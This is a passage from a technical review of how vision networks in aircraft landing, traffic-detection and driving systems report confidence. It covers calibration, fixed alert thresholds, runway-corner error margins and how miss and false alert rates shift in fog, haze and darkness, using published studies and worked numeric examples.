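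A temperature of about 19, fitted on simulated images, raised the low ECE on real images from 0.035 to 0.642 because it lowered scores near 1 that had been right. The robot's second model, a terrain classifier, must label every patch of the image. Its ECE was similar in simulation (0.385) and on real images (0.403), and a correction fitted in simulation reduced the real-image ECE to 0.071.

The same thing can happen with traffic. In this invented example, each correct box covers a different aircraft:

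| | Clear air | Haze |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft present | 100 | 100 |
| Boxes scored 0.95 | 60, of which 57 correct | 20, of which 19 correct |
| Boxes scored 0.60 | 40, of which 16 correct | none |
| D-ECE | 0.08 | 0 |
| Aircraft missed | 27 | 81 |

If haze pushes the doubtful boxes, and many of the good ones, below the detector's minimum score, the remaining boxes can be perfectly calibrated even though the miss rate has tripled. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the scene that a model labels alongside its accuracy and ECE. For traffic alerts, the corresponding figure is the miss rate. To measure it, someone must mark every aircraft in the test images, including those the detector missed.

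### Judging a detector at its deployed threshold

Average precision covers the whole range of scores, so it doesn't show how a detector performs at the one threshold an operator uses. Oksuz and colleagues instead judge detectors by the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), computed only on boxes above the chosen threshold:

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_{\text{false}} + N_{\text{missed}} + \sum_{i} e_i}{N_{\text{false}} + N_{\text{missed}} + N_{\text{correct}}}$$

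The sum runs over the correct boxes, and $e_i$ is the localisation error of each, from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for a box that only just meets the overlap limit. With 80 correct boxes at an average error of 0.2, 20 missed objects and 10 false boxes, LRP is (10 + 20 + 16)/110 = 0.42. Missed objects raise LRP but have no effect on D-ECE.

Oksuz and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the value that minimized LRP on validation data. On COCO this was about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and each then returned about six boxes per image. A shared threshold of 0.5 would have been too high for ATSS and too low for Faster R-CNN. This method does not replace the cost rule, because LRP weights a missed object and a false box equally, so the threshold it selects would be too high for an alert where a miss is much worse.

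Both groups report calibration and LRP before and after a shift. Oksuz and colleagues trained on the driving dataset nuImages and tested on 45,000 images from another driving dataset, BDD100K, with and without added corruption. Kuzucu and colleagues trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and tested it on ordinary and foggy versions of the dataset. The scores of the corrected detectors in the table were adjusted using validation data from the training domain.

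| Detector | Shift | Calibration error | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, corrected | corruption | 0.095 → 0.072 | 0.73 → 0.83 |
| ATSS, corrected | corruption | 0.088 → 0.068 | 0.72 → 0.82 |
| Deformable DETR, uncorrected | fog | 0.203 → 0.185 | 0.57 → 0.69 |
| Deformable DETR, corrected | fog | 0.090 → 0.100 | 0.57 → 0.70 |

The calibration error is LaECE in the first two rows and LaECE₀ in the others. In three of the four rows, it fell while detection got worse. In the remaining row, it rose slightly, so the correction still worked well in fog, but it did not improve detection. The first two rows make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Oksuz and colleagues allowed them to reject the most heavily corrupted images without penalty.

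Detector performance can drop sharply even without bad weather. Faster R-CNN's LRP error rose from 0.54 on nuImages, where Oksuz and colleagues chose its threshold, to 0.73 on the uncorrupted BDD100K images. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most of the detector's errors on BDD100K were missed objects. It adds that both groups tuned their thresholds once, on data from the training domain, so neither can guarantee a miss rate after a shift.

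Some later work uses several confidence floors instead of one. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies 3D object detectors, averages the calibration error over twelve floors from 0.05 to 0.60. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it is less useful for setting an alert threshold, because calibration can be poor at that threshold even when the average is good.

### When the camera changes

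The camera can also cause a shift, for example when it lengthens the exposure at dusk or when an airline replaces it. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a benchmark of photographs taken under controlled changes in lighting and camera settings. A real camera photographed 1,000 images on a monitor, with the room lights on and off. Under each lighting condition, it used every combination of three light sensitivities (ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures, plus five shots on automatic exposure, for a total of 64,000 test photographs.

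The paper reports that networks that do well on the usual robustness benchmarks may not do well on ImageNet-ES, and that existing software augmentations don't reproduce its shifts. It also found that better camera settings could improve accuracy significantly. A second benchmark, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, which *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes as more realistic than images on a monitor. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) uses both benchmarks and proposes adapting the camera to the scene and the network, on the principle that no fixed setting is best for every scene.

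Both benchmarks test classifiers, and direct measurements of how camera settings affect a detector's calibration seem to be scarce. The one-feature model gives some idea of the effect. Light arrives at random, which produces noise whose variance is proportional to the amount of light. If the camera cuts its exposure to a quarter, contrast falls by a factor of 0.25 and the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 0.5. The calibration slope $a/b^2$ is then 0.25/0.25 = 1, so the scores stay calibrated, but the AUC drops from 0.92 to 0.76.

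If the camera then amplifies the signal fourfold to restore the brightness, contrast returns to its old value but the noise is twice its old value. The AUC stays at 0.76 because amplification adds no information, while the slope falls to 1/4. The scores are now badly overconfident, and a reported probability of 0.9 means about 0.63. These numbers are only illustrative, since real cameras have other sources of noise and many networks rescale brightness themselves. Even so, a team has reason to freeze the automatic exposure and gain settings together with the threshold, and to test across the full range those settings can reach. ImageNet-ES varies only sensitivity, shutter speed, aperture and light, so a new lens or stronger image compression would need a separate test.

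Detection rates at a fixed threshold can also vary between individual sensors. The clearest figures come from sonar, in *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026). At one common threshold, the system found 82.8% of 431 targets overall, but the rate ranged from 69.2% to 90.6% across the three sensor units. Its ECE was between 0.003 and 0.012 at every stage of training, so the scores looked very well calibrated overall. The lowest rate matches 36 of the 52 targets recorded by one unit, which is a small sample, but the upper end of a 95% interval is about 80%, still below the overall rate. The units may also have surveyed different stretches of seabed, so the hardware may not be the only cause. Similarly, an airline with a camera on each of 200 aircraft could have an acceptable miss rate across the fleet but a much higher one on a few aircraft. The paper recommends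 calibrating for each survey wherever a contract sets a minimum detection rate.

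## Confidence estimates in aircraft vision systems

Camera-based landing systems estimate the position of the runway or the aircraft, so they express confidence as a margin of error in pixels or metres. Three teams have compared these margins with the actual errors, mostly on images similar to the training data. The margins ranged from slightly too narrow to about twice as wide as they should have been. One team also describes an approach in fog in which the network failed in several frames and its margins did not reliably widen. For traffic detectors, nobody seems to have published calibration figures in fog, haze or darkness.

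### What a landing system reports

A camera can give the crew a position that does not depend on radio equipment at the airport. Ducoffe and colleagues also consider future aircraft with a single pilot, who may not be able to do every landing task alone. In a common design, a network marks the four runway corners in the image. A conventional program then searches for the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from which the surveyed corners would appear at those pixels.

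A small pixel error can cause a large position error. A runway of width $w$ at distance $d$ appears about $fw/d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose $f$ is 4,000 and $w$ is 45 metres. From 1 km away, the runway is 180 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 6 metres. From 4 km away, it is 45 pixels wide, and the same error changes the estimated distance by about 90 metres. Any system that uses the position therefore needs an estimate of how far off each runway corner might be.

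### Calibration when the output is a position

For each corner coordinate, the network outputs a predicted value $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the prediction is calibrated when

$$P(y \le \mu + z_\rho\,\sigma) = \rho \quad \text{for every } \rho \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Here $y$ is the true coordinate, and a standard normal variable is below $z_\rho$ with probability $\rho$. About 68% of true coordinates should lie within one $\sigma$ of the prediction, and 95% within 1.96 $\sigma$.

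The normalised error, $(y-\mu)/\sigma$, is easier to check. For a calibrated network, it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the network is overconfident, and its 95% intervals contain the true value only 90% of the time. A standard deviation below 1 means the network is underconfident. A nonzero mean indicates a bias that rescaling $\sigma$ cannot remove, just as temperature scaling cannot remove an offset in the log-odds.

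The network learns $\sigma$ from its own errors in training. Apart from a constant, the log loss for one coordinate is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma.$$

Averaged over frames that look alike to the network, this loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error on those frames. A network trained only on clear approaches learns to predict the size of its errors on those approaches. In haze its $\sigma$ may well rise, because a faint runway looks a bit like a distant one, but the training does not ensure that it rises by the right amount.

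### Runway corners on the LARD images

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained three networks on the LARD runway images. Each network produces a map of scores for each runway corner, applies softmax across the map, and takes the weighted average location as its estimate. The mean error was 0.80 pixels for the smallest network, 0.65 for the next and 0.50 for the largest. With a more conventional output layer, the same three networks had errors of 1.5, 2.5 and 10.6 pixels.

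The paper gives calibration results only for the smallest network. That network was slightly overconfident, with a calibration curve close to the diagonal. Widening every predicted deviation by about 20% would have made it fully calibrated on the validation images.

Those validation images were randomly sampled from the same data as the training images. LARD's training set covers only 32 runways, so a random split almost certainly puts the same runways in both sets. The good calibration therefore applies to new views of familiar runways, and the experiment did not test new airports or weather. Valentin and colleagues also cropped each image to contain the whole runway, so the system did not have to locate it. They call for further studies on real images, since LARD is mostly synthetic.

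Valentin and colleagues say that the model's predicted deviations, $\sigma$, can be trusted only on data to which the model generalises. On unfamiliar images, it may be highly confident and badly wrong. An alert that sounds when $\sigma$ exceeds a fixed limit would not sound then, so they add a second check that does not rely on $\sigma$ alone.

### The geometric consistency check

The check comes from satellite navigation, where a receiver often picks up more satellites than it needs to find its position. The extra signals let it test whether all the measured distances fit one location. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Runway corners provide a similar surplus, because a runway has a known shape. For each frame, the system takes these steps:

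1. Find the pose that best fits the predicted corners, giving less weight to corners with a large $\sigma$.
2. Project the surveyed corners into the image from that pose.
3. Subtract the projected corners from the predicted ones, and remove any part of the difference that a small change of pose could explain.
4. Divide each remaining difference by its $\sigma$, square the results and add them up.
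5. Reject the frame if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Four corners give eight measurements, and a pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation. This leaves two degrees of freedom. If the predicted deviations are right and the errors are independent, the sum $S$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

$$P(S > t) = e^{-t/2}.$$

For a false alert rate of 1%, the threshold is $t = -2\ln 0.01 = 9.21$.

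Now suppose the true errors are $r$ times the predicted deviations. The sum becomes $r^2$ times as large, and the false alert rate rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha^{1/r^2}$. With $r = 1.5$, it is $0.01^{1/2.25}$, or about 13%. The effect is much worse for a threshold designed to give very few false alerts:

| True error relative to predicted | Threshold of 9.21 | Threshold of 27.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.03% | almost none |
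| 1 | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 1.2 | 4% | 68 in a million |
| 1.5 | 13% | 2,150 in a million |
| 2 | 32% | 31,600 in a million |

The row for 1.2 matches the slight overconfidence on LARD. A calibration error that looks minor on a plot could therefore quadruple the false alerts at the first threshold and multiply them by 68 at the second. Valentin and colleagues found that the whole distribution of $S$ closely matched the theory on the validation images, but errors in the far tail, where the threshold lies, can be hard to see on such a plot.

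The paper's printed algorithm rejects a frame when the chi-squared probability density at $S$ is above a limit. With two degrees of freedom, this density is highest when $S$ is smallest, so the rule would reject the frames that fit best. The test works if the algorithm instead uses the cumulative probability, with a limit of 0.99 for 1% false alerts, and the rest of the paper is consistent with that reading.

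Slight underconfidence makes the check less sensitive and reduces false alarms. The paper claims the reverse, which contradicts what its own explanation implies a few sentences earlier. The check rejects a frame when the unexplained difference exceeds $\sqrt{9.21}$, or about 3, predicted standard deviations. If $\sigma$ is 1 pixel on every coordinate, the threshold is about 3 pixels, and if $\sigma$ is 2 pixels, it is about 6. For a system that uses the position, margins that are too wide are safer than margins that are too narrow, but they make this check miss more faults.

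### What the check can and cannot catch

In one failure that Valentin and colleagues show, the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close. No pose could fit both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so $S$ was large. They then moved the far corners by 184 metres in all the validation images, and the resulting values of $S$ were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of fault at one size, and smaller displacements would be harder to detect.

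The check misses errors that move the corners together. If all four shift a few pixels to the left, the picture looks almost exactly as it would from an aircraft with its nose pointing slightly further right. The program finds that pose, sees almost no mismatch with the corners, and passes the frame. A replacement camera mounted slightly out of line would have this effect on every frame. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can make a fault undetectable.

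Even when errors are independent, the check misses most of the error. The eight corner coordinates can err in eight independent directions, and a change of pose can account for six of them. If errors are equally large in every direction, $S$ captures on average only a quarter of the total squared error.

Whether the check helps in haze depends on the kind of error haze causes. If the corner errors grow independently while $\sigma$ stays the same, the check rejects more often, as it should, because the reported margins are too narrow. If haze shifts the corners in the same direction, the position can drift without a large $\sigma$ or a rejection. Valentin and colleagues did not test the check on hazy images.

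### YOLO-Pose and the foggy approach at Charlotte

Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, add error margins to a landing network that is already trained. The base network is a small YOLO-Pose model, which detects key points as well as boxes, trained on a large internal Airbus dataset of landings. They freeze its weights and train extra output layers to predict an error ellipse around each runway corner. A single temperature, fitted on separate calibration images, then scales all the ellipses. The predicted corner positions do not change, so a manufacturer would not have to revalidate them.

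On test images from the same dataset, the share of true corners inside the ellipses was close to the stated share. The paper shows this in plots, so its results are hard to compare with the 20% on LARD. The method can also drop any corner whose ellipse exceeds a set size, which amounts to a fixed threshold on confidence. Dropping these corners improved the calibration of the remaining ones.

The assumption of normal errors held up better for runways than for other objects. On COCO photographs of people, applying the temperature roughly halved the mismatch between predicted and actual variance for the larger of two networks, from 0.154 to 0.081. But it more than doubled the error in coverage, the share of true points inside the stated intervals, from 0.025 to 0.060. Very large errors, such as confusing a left leg with a right one, were more common than under a normal distribution. Runway corners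 are harder to confuse in clear air, but this may not hold in fog, and a single temperature cannot correct for a change in the shape of the error distribution.

Klushyn and colleagues found that the margins on the aircraft's position were less accurate than those on the corners. They attribute this to two simplifications in the conversion from pixels to metres. It treats the camera geometry as linear near the estimate, which fails at long range, where the runway covers few pixels, and it treats the camera's lens and mounting data as exact. Valentin and colleagues had used the same simplified conversion in their 2024 study of position estimates, and reported that it was about a hundred times faster than the alternatives but sometimes overconfident. Calibrated corners therefore do not guarantee a calibrated position, so a team that sets an alert on position error also has to check the calibration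 of the position estimates.

The evidence most relevant to a fixed threshold is a foggy approach at Charlotte Douglas International Airport, which Klushyn and colleagues describe as a shift from the training data. The model failed in several frames, and the predicted ellipses did not consistently reflect the failures. The paper gives no count of failed frames and no calibration figure for the fog, so this single example cannot show how often such failures happen. It does show that a network that is well calibrated on familiar approaches can fail in fog without warning.

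Such a failure also affects the aircraft's combined position estimate when the camera is used with other sensors. Navigation systems usually combine measurements with a Kalman filter, which weights each one in inverse proportion to its reported variance. If the camera reports a $\sigma$ of 5 metres and another sensor reports 10 metres, the camera gets 80% of the weight. If fog has put the camera's estimate 40 metres off and the other sensor is exactly right, the combined position is 32 metres off, with a reported $\sigma$ of only 4.5 metres.

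Using more frames may not help. A 2024 study by Valentin and colleagues combined frames in a Kalman filter and halved the reported uncertainty over one approach without losing calibration. But the standard filter assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated, which is typically untrue of a vision model, according to the paper. Averaging 25 unrelated errors divides their standard deviation by five, but it does not reduce an error that fog causes in the same direction in every frame. Valentin and colleagues suggest using frames further apart in time, but fog can last for the whole approach.

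Another option is to measure the error of the combined position directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (Jang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for an aircraft that steers a fuel probe into a basket behind a tanker. The method uses conformal prediction to turn errors from calibration runs into a fixed margin, and adds a second margin for the aircraft's motion. In simulation, the probe passed through the centre of the basket area in 45 of 50 runs with both margins and 34 of 50 without them. However, a fixed margin does not widen in bad weather, and Jang and colleagues note that real data often violate the assumption behind conformal prediction's guarantee.

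### The Daedalean flight tests

The fullest published calibration figures come from an older system, a prototype by the Swiss company Daedalean. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the system. The prototype's network outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline instead of four corners, because trees or weather can hide a corner. Six numbers are just enough to determine the six unknowns of the pose, leaving none spare for a consistency check like the one for corners.

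The system averages the predictions of four networks. The ensemble's predicted variance is the mean of the networks' variances plus the variance of their predictions. If every network predicts a $\sigma$ of 1 pixel and their predictions for the runway threshold's position are 40, 41, 43 and 44 pixels, the total variance is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, so the ensemble's $\sigma$ is 1.9 pixels. The table gives the normalised errors on validation images, which include new approaches to familiar runways as well as some unfamiliar runways. The last column is the factor by which the predicted standard deviations were too large.

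| Output | Mean | Standard deviation | Too wide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.28 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.09 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Inclination angle | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Left-right angle | 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Bisector angle | 0.00 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Distance to runway threshold | −0.11 | 0.73 | 1.4 |

The ensemble was underconfident on all six outputs, consistent with results for ensembles of classifiers on familiar images. A single network fitted the validation data better. Balduzzi and colleagues had expected four similar networks to agree too much, and suggest that the large disagreement may be a sign of unstable training.

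Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the table to avoid distorting a later analysis. Its errors had a clear bias, probably from a lack of training data, which makes it the most relevant case for a new airport. They add that the bias in the validation results comes mostly from runways the network had never seen. Wide margins can partly compensate for a bias, but recalibrating $\sigma$ to match familiar runways would remove that protection.

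In March 2021 the prototype flew on a Cessna 182 in Florida, with FAA staff on board. The team had designed it for daylight, with the sun at least 5° above the horizon and visibility above 4 km. It worked well on two of four approaches to an unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system could not lock on to the correct runway. Its reported uncertainty was very high and it gave no guidance, as a low-confidence alert should work.

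On a second flight, which began before sunset, the system worked well on another unfamiliar runway at Vero Beach despite severe glare. As the light faded on later approaches, the distance at which it detected the runway fell from about 1.4 nautical miles to just over 1. On the final landing, in low light outside its design limits, it did not detect the runway at all. The FAA pilots noted that they could still see the runway in evening conditions when the system could not detect it. The camera had a fixed aperture and a 5-millisecond limit on exposure, so its images were darker than the pilots' view.

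These flights tested whether the guidance was usable, and the report gives no calibration figures for glare or dusk. The prototype also flew without its detector for unfamiliar images, which the team had not finished. One version of that detector rejects a frame when the ensemble's predicted variance exceeds a fixed limit, such as a high percentile of the values seen in training. This version therefore depends on the variance rising in unfamiliar conditions, which the flights did not test.

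Another error came from an incorrect runway width in the system's database, which made the system slightly underestimate its distance and altitude on one runway. The network's estimates of pixel error cannot account for this kind of error, even when they are perfectly calibrated.

### Traffic detection

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) studies an airborne traffic-detection system in which a network draws bounding boxes around other aircraft and a controller commands a climb or descent based on the intruder's estimated position and speed. Calibration matters for both the confidence score that an aircraft is present and the position estimate that the controller uses.

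*AVOIDDS* (2023) provides a public dataset for this task, with images labelled by environmental condition, along with baseline YOLOv8 detectors and a collision-avoidance simulator. A team could use the labels to measure miss rate and calibration at its own alert threshold in each condition. No one seems to have published such figures for traffic detectors in fog, in haze, at night or over new airports. The same gap exists for runway corners in fog, haze and darkness, so a team would have to collect labelled images in each condition before it could say what a reported $\sigma$ of 1 pixel means there.

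## What happens to a fixed threshold when conditions change

A fixed threshold produces different miss and false alert rates in different conditions. Correcting the confidence scores can undo only part of the change, because haze and darkness also make hazards harder to tell from the background. Even a perfect correction sometimes increases the number of misses.

### Alert rates in the one-feature model

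The one-feature model from the discussion of temperature scaling shows how large these changes can be. The network reduces each frame to one number $x$, whose mean is $+m$ in frames with traffic and $-m$ in frames without. Here $m = 1.5$, half the frames contain traffic, and the alert sounds at a score of 0.9 or more.

A score of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20. The network reports log-odds of $2mx = 3x$, so the alert sounds when $x$ is at least 0.73. In clear conditions, this threshold is 0.77 standard deviations below the mean for frames with traffic, so 22% of those frames are missed. It is 2.23 standard deviations above the mean for frames without traffic, so 1.3% of those frames trigger a false alert.

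The cutoff stays at 0.73 when conditions change, but the distributions around it move:

| Condition | Traffic missed | False alerts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 22% | 1.3% | 0.98 |
| Contrast halved | 49% | 6.9% | 0.86 |
| Noise 1.5 times larger | 30% | 6.8% | 0.92 |
| Every $x$ raised by 0.5 | 10% | 4.2% | 0.98 |
| Every $x$ lowered by 0.5 | 39% | 0.3% | 0.98 |

Lower contrast and higher noise each increase both misses and false alerts, whereas an offset in $x$ increases one and reduces the other. If every $x$ rises, the system misses less than half as much traffic as before, but the crew get three times as many false alerts and will probably complain. If every $x$ falls, false alerts almost disappear and nobody notices the extra misses, so the system seems to have improved.

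A retrained network also needs a new threshold, even if the weather stays the same. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) found that suitable confidence thresholds varied greatly between training runs of detectors with the same feature extraction.

### What recalibration restores

Suppose the team corrects the scores perfectly for the halved contrast, so that a reported 0.9 becomes 0.75. A score of 0.9 again means a 90% chance of traffic, and the alert sounds only when $x$ is at least 1.46. False alerts return to 1.3%, but the miss rate rises from 49% to 76%.

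The correction has worked as intended. At half contrast, few frames with traffic contain enough evidence to justify a probability of 0.9. Because it was overconfident, the uncorrected network also alerted on frames with weaker evidence, some of which happened to contain real traffic.

The next table repeats the perfect correction for the other conditions. Its last column gives the false alert rate if the team instead moves the threshold to keep the miss rate at 22%.

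| Condition | Missed after correction | False alerts after correction | False alerts with misses kept at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast halved | 76% | 1.3% | 23% |
| Noise 1.5 times larger | 54% | 1.8% | 11% |
| Either offset | 22% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The offsets damage only calibration, so the correction restores both original rates. Halved contrast also damages discrimination, which no correction or new threshold can repair. The team can use the last column to tell the two kinds of damage apart, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If the team can recover the old miss rate without extra false alerts, the scores have only shifted. At half contrast, recovering it takes 18 times as many false alerts, which shows that the network has lost much of its ability to separate traffic from background.

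Whether recalibration helps depends on why the team chose 0.9. Under the cost rule, 0.9 is the right threshold if a false alert is nine times as bad as a miss. In that case, the recalibrated system makes better decisions, even with a miss rate of 76%. But few people would choose that ratio for traffic alerts. If the team picked 0.9 because it gave an acceptable miss rate on development data, recalibration moves the miss rate further from that level.

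### The same error at a threshold of 0.1

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alert, an alert threshold of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, minimizes expected loss. When contrast is halved, the true odds are the square root of the reported odds, so a reported 0.1 corresponds to true odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 0.25. The system therefore gives no alert until the true probability of traffic reaches 0.25. Just below that point, counting a false alert as a loss of 1, the expected loss is about 2.25 without an alert, three times the loss of about 0.75 with one.

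The expected loss, averaged over all frames, is 0.17 in clear conditions and 0.56 at half contrast. Perfect recalibration lowers the half-contrast loss to 0.44. Miscalibration therefore accounts for about 30% of the increase, and lost discrimination for the rest.

The preprint *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* gives a measured example. It trains a second model to turn an object detector's outputs into the probability that each box contains a real object. On held-out images from BDD100K, the dataset it was trained on, this model's ECE was only about 0.001. A user who accepts ten false alarms to avoid one miss should keep every box with a probability of at least 1/11, or 9.1%. But on real photographs of fog from another dataset, DAWN, 17% of the boxes at that threshold contained real objects. The threshold therefore discarded boxes that should have been kept, and in effect allowed only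 about five false alarms per avoided miss instead of ten.

A calibration slope does no harm at a threshold of 0.5, because the log-odds there are zero, but the harm grows as the threshold moves towards 0 or 1. Safety alerts tend to have thresholds well away from 0.5 because misses and false alerts rarely matter equally.

### From clear days to night

The same preprint tested how well a threshold carries over from day to night. It used YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs, without adjusting its weights. The miss budget was 20%, so on average the detector could miss at most a fifth of the labelled objects in an image. It set the threshold on held-out images using conformal risk control, which adds a margin to account for the limited number of images.

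With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, depending on the weather. Choosing a new threshold for each night condition brought the miss rate back within the allowed limit, but produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. At ten frames a second, even the lower figure is 430 false boxes every second. Requiring several consecutive detections would remove many of them, but probably some real objects as well.

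These numbers arise partly because the detector never found 11% to 18% of the objects, even though it kept every box with a score of at least 0.001. No threshold above that floor can recover those objects. A budget of 20% therefore leaves only 2 to 9 percentage points for objects that score below the threshold, so the threshold has to be very low. No change to the threshold could meet a budget of 10%.

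These results cover the thresholds chosen separately for each condition. The preprint also proposes a system in which the user sets the acceptable number of false alarms per avoided miss. That system has been fitted and some checks have been run, but the full evaluation on BDD100K and DAWN and the step that would add a miss guarantee for each condition are still only planned.

A change of dataset can cause even more misses than nightfall. When Oksuz and colleagues moved Faster R-CNN from nuImages to BDD100K, the detector missed 58% of objects at its chosen threshold, while only 13% of its boxes were false, according to the preprint's summary. A box needed an overlap of just 0.1 to count as a match, so loosely drawn boxes explain few of the misses.

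### Why a new threshold may gain little

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) seems to contradict the night results. It tested a vehicle detector in different weather and lighting, and found that its behaviour in each night condition differed from its behaviour on clear days by at least four times the largest difference between two samples of the same condition. Yet choosing a separate threshold for each condition raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 0.014, and lowered it slightly on rainy nights. The gain was larger for large objects, reaching 0.032 on clear nights.

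F1 gives similar weight to misses and false boxes, so the threshold that maximises it is usually not far from a true probability of 0.5. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, that threshold corresponds to about 0.36. With a calibration slope of 0.5, a reported 0.36 means a true probability of 0.43, so changing the threshold would correct little. The same slope has a much larger effect on a threshold of 0.1.

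The preprint also found little benefit from separate thresholds when it measured total cost instead of misses alone. Their total cost was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This fits the night results, where a new threshold reduced misses only by adding many false boxes. A team with a strict limit on misses still needs to know how the threshold performs in each condition, but it shouldn't expect a new threshold to make up for distinctions the detector can no longer make.

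### Fewer genuine alerts without a higher false alert rate

Precision, the share of alerts that are genuine, can fall without the network becoming worse. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a camera check for car braking at a fixed threshold of 0.025. The check found nearly every obstacle by day and all of them in the evening. Its precision was 77% in controlled daytime tests and 78% in ordinary daytime driving, but only 27% in the evening. The paper attributes the fall to street lights and reflective surfaces.

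The paper's rounded figures are enough to work out the underlying counts, since only one set of whole numbers fits all three groups and the total:

| Condition | Cases | Real obstacles | False alerts | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled daytime | 99 | 63 | 19 of 36 | 53% |
| Ordinary daytime | 126 | 82 | 23 of 44 | 52% |
| Evening | 92 | 14 | 38 of 78 | 49% |

Precision fell in the evening because only 15% of the evening cases had a real obstacle, compared with about 65% by day. The false alert rate was about the same in both, at roughly half of all harmless cases, but the daytime tests contained too few harmless cases to make this obvious. Street lights may still have caused many of the evening false alerts. But because the rate was just as high in daylight, a better night camera might not help much if the system annoyed drivers in the evening.

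### Averages over mixed weather

A team might prepare for bad weather by including some in its development data. Suppose 95% of the held-out encounters are in clear air, with a miss rate of 4%, and 5% are in haze, with a miss rate of 24%. The average miss rate is 5%, so the system meets a budget of 5%. But for an aircraft that spends its whole approach in haze, the system's miss rate is 24%.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that weather lasts for minutes, so consecutive images are not the random draws that the usual guarantees assume. In the preprint's test on DAWN, the detector used a single threshold for all weather and missed 25% of objects in fog, above the limit of 20%. The miss rate in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Fog was common in this dataset, accounting for 256 of the 889 images with clean labels. With a separate threshold for each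 kind of weather, the detector missed about 19% of objects in each, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

Persistent weather also makes repeated looks less protective. Suppose the system has five chances to detect an aircraft, its average miss rate is 5% per frame, and misses are independent apart from the effect of weather. If haze affected 5% of frames at random, the chance of missing all five times would be $0.05^5$, or about 0.3 in a million. If haze lasts for the whole approach, the chance is $0.24^5$ on a hazy approach, or about 800 in a million. Averaged over all approaches, it is 40 in a million, more than 100 times the chance with random haze.

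A rule that requires consecutive detections is also sensitive to small changes. The aircraft detector of James and colleagues had to detect an aircraft in 31 frames in a row. If it detects an aircraft in 99% of frames and its misses are independent, it will detect the aircraft in all 31 frames of a given two-second window 73% of the time. At a 95% detection rate, that falls to 20%. Real misses tend to come in runs, which would make the drop smaller, but a team still has to test the whole rule in each condition.

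An average over test conditions also depends on which conditions the team includes. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tested one classifier on 15 kinds of image corruption. Its error rate ranged from 25% under a slight change in brightness to 93% under severe impulse noise, so the average could be almost anything between those values, depending on the mix. The mix can also affect which confidence score is best at identifying errors. In one comparison, the score that did better on every kind of corruption in the first half of the test did clearly worse on a particular mix in the second half.

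Splitting the data into "clear" and "fog" may still be too coarse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added ten densities of artificial fog to videos of small drones filmed from the ground. A detector trained on clear images lost 96% of its average precision between clear air and the thickest fog, with the steepest loss between the first density and about the sixth. In one example frame, the detector found the drone at the two lightest densities, though its confidence fell, and missed it from the third onwards. A miss rate averaged over all ten densities would be too high for light fog and too low for thick fog.

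As with other synthetic fog, these densities don't correspond to visibility in metres. The filter was also strongest at the centre of the image, where most of the drones were. The drones were fairly large (median 93 pixels in the test videos), so the results may not carry over to distant aircraft.

### Low-confidence alerts can flood the crew or stay silent

The one-feature model shows that a low-confidence alert may not sound more often when the network makes more errors, even though it is supposed to. The network now reports whichever of "traffic" and "no traffic" is more probable, and the alert sounds when the network's confidence is below 0.9.

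| Condition | Network wrong | Alert sounds | Wrong when no alert sounds | Share of errors with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 7% | 21% | 1.6% | 19% |
| Contrast halved | 23% | 42% | 12% | 30% |
| Noise 1.5 times larger | 16% | 24% | 8.9% | 43% |
| Contrast and noise halved | 7% | 48% | 0.3% | 2% |

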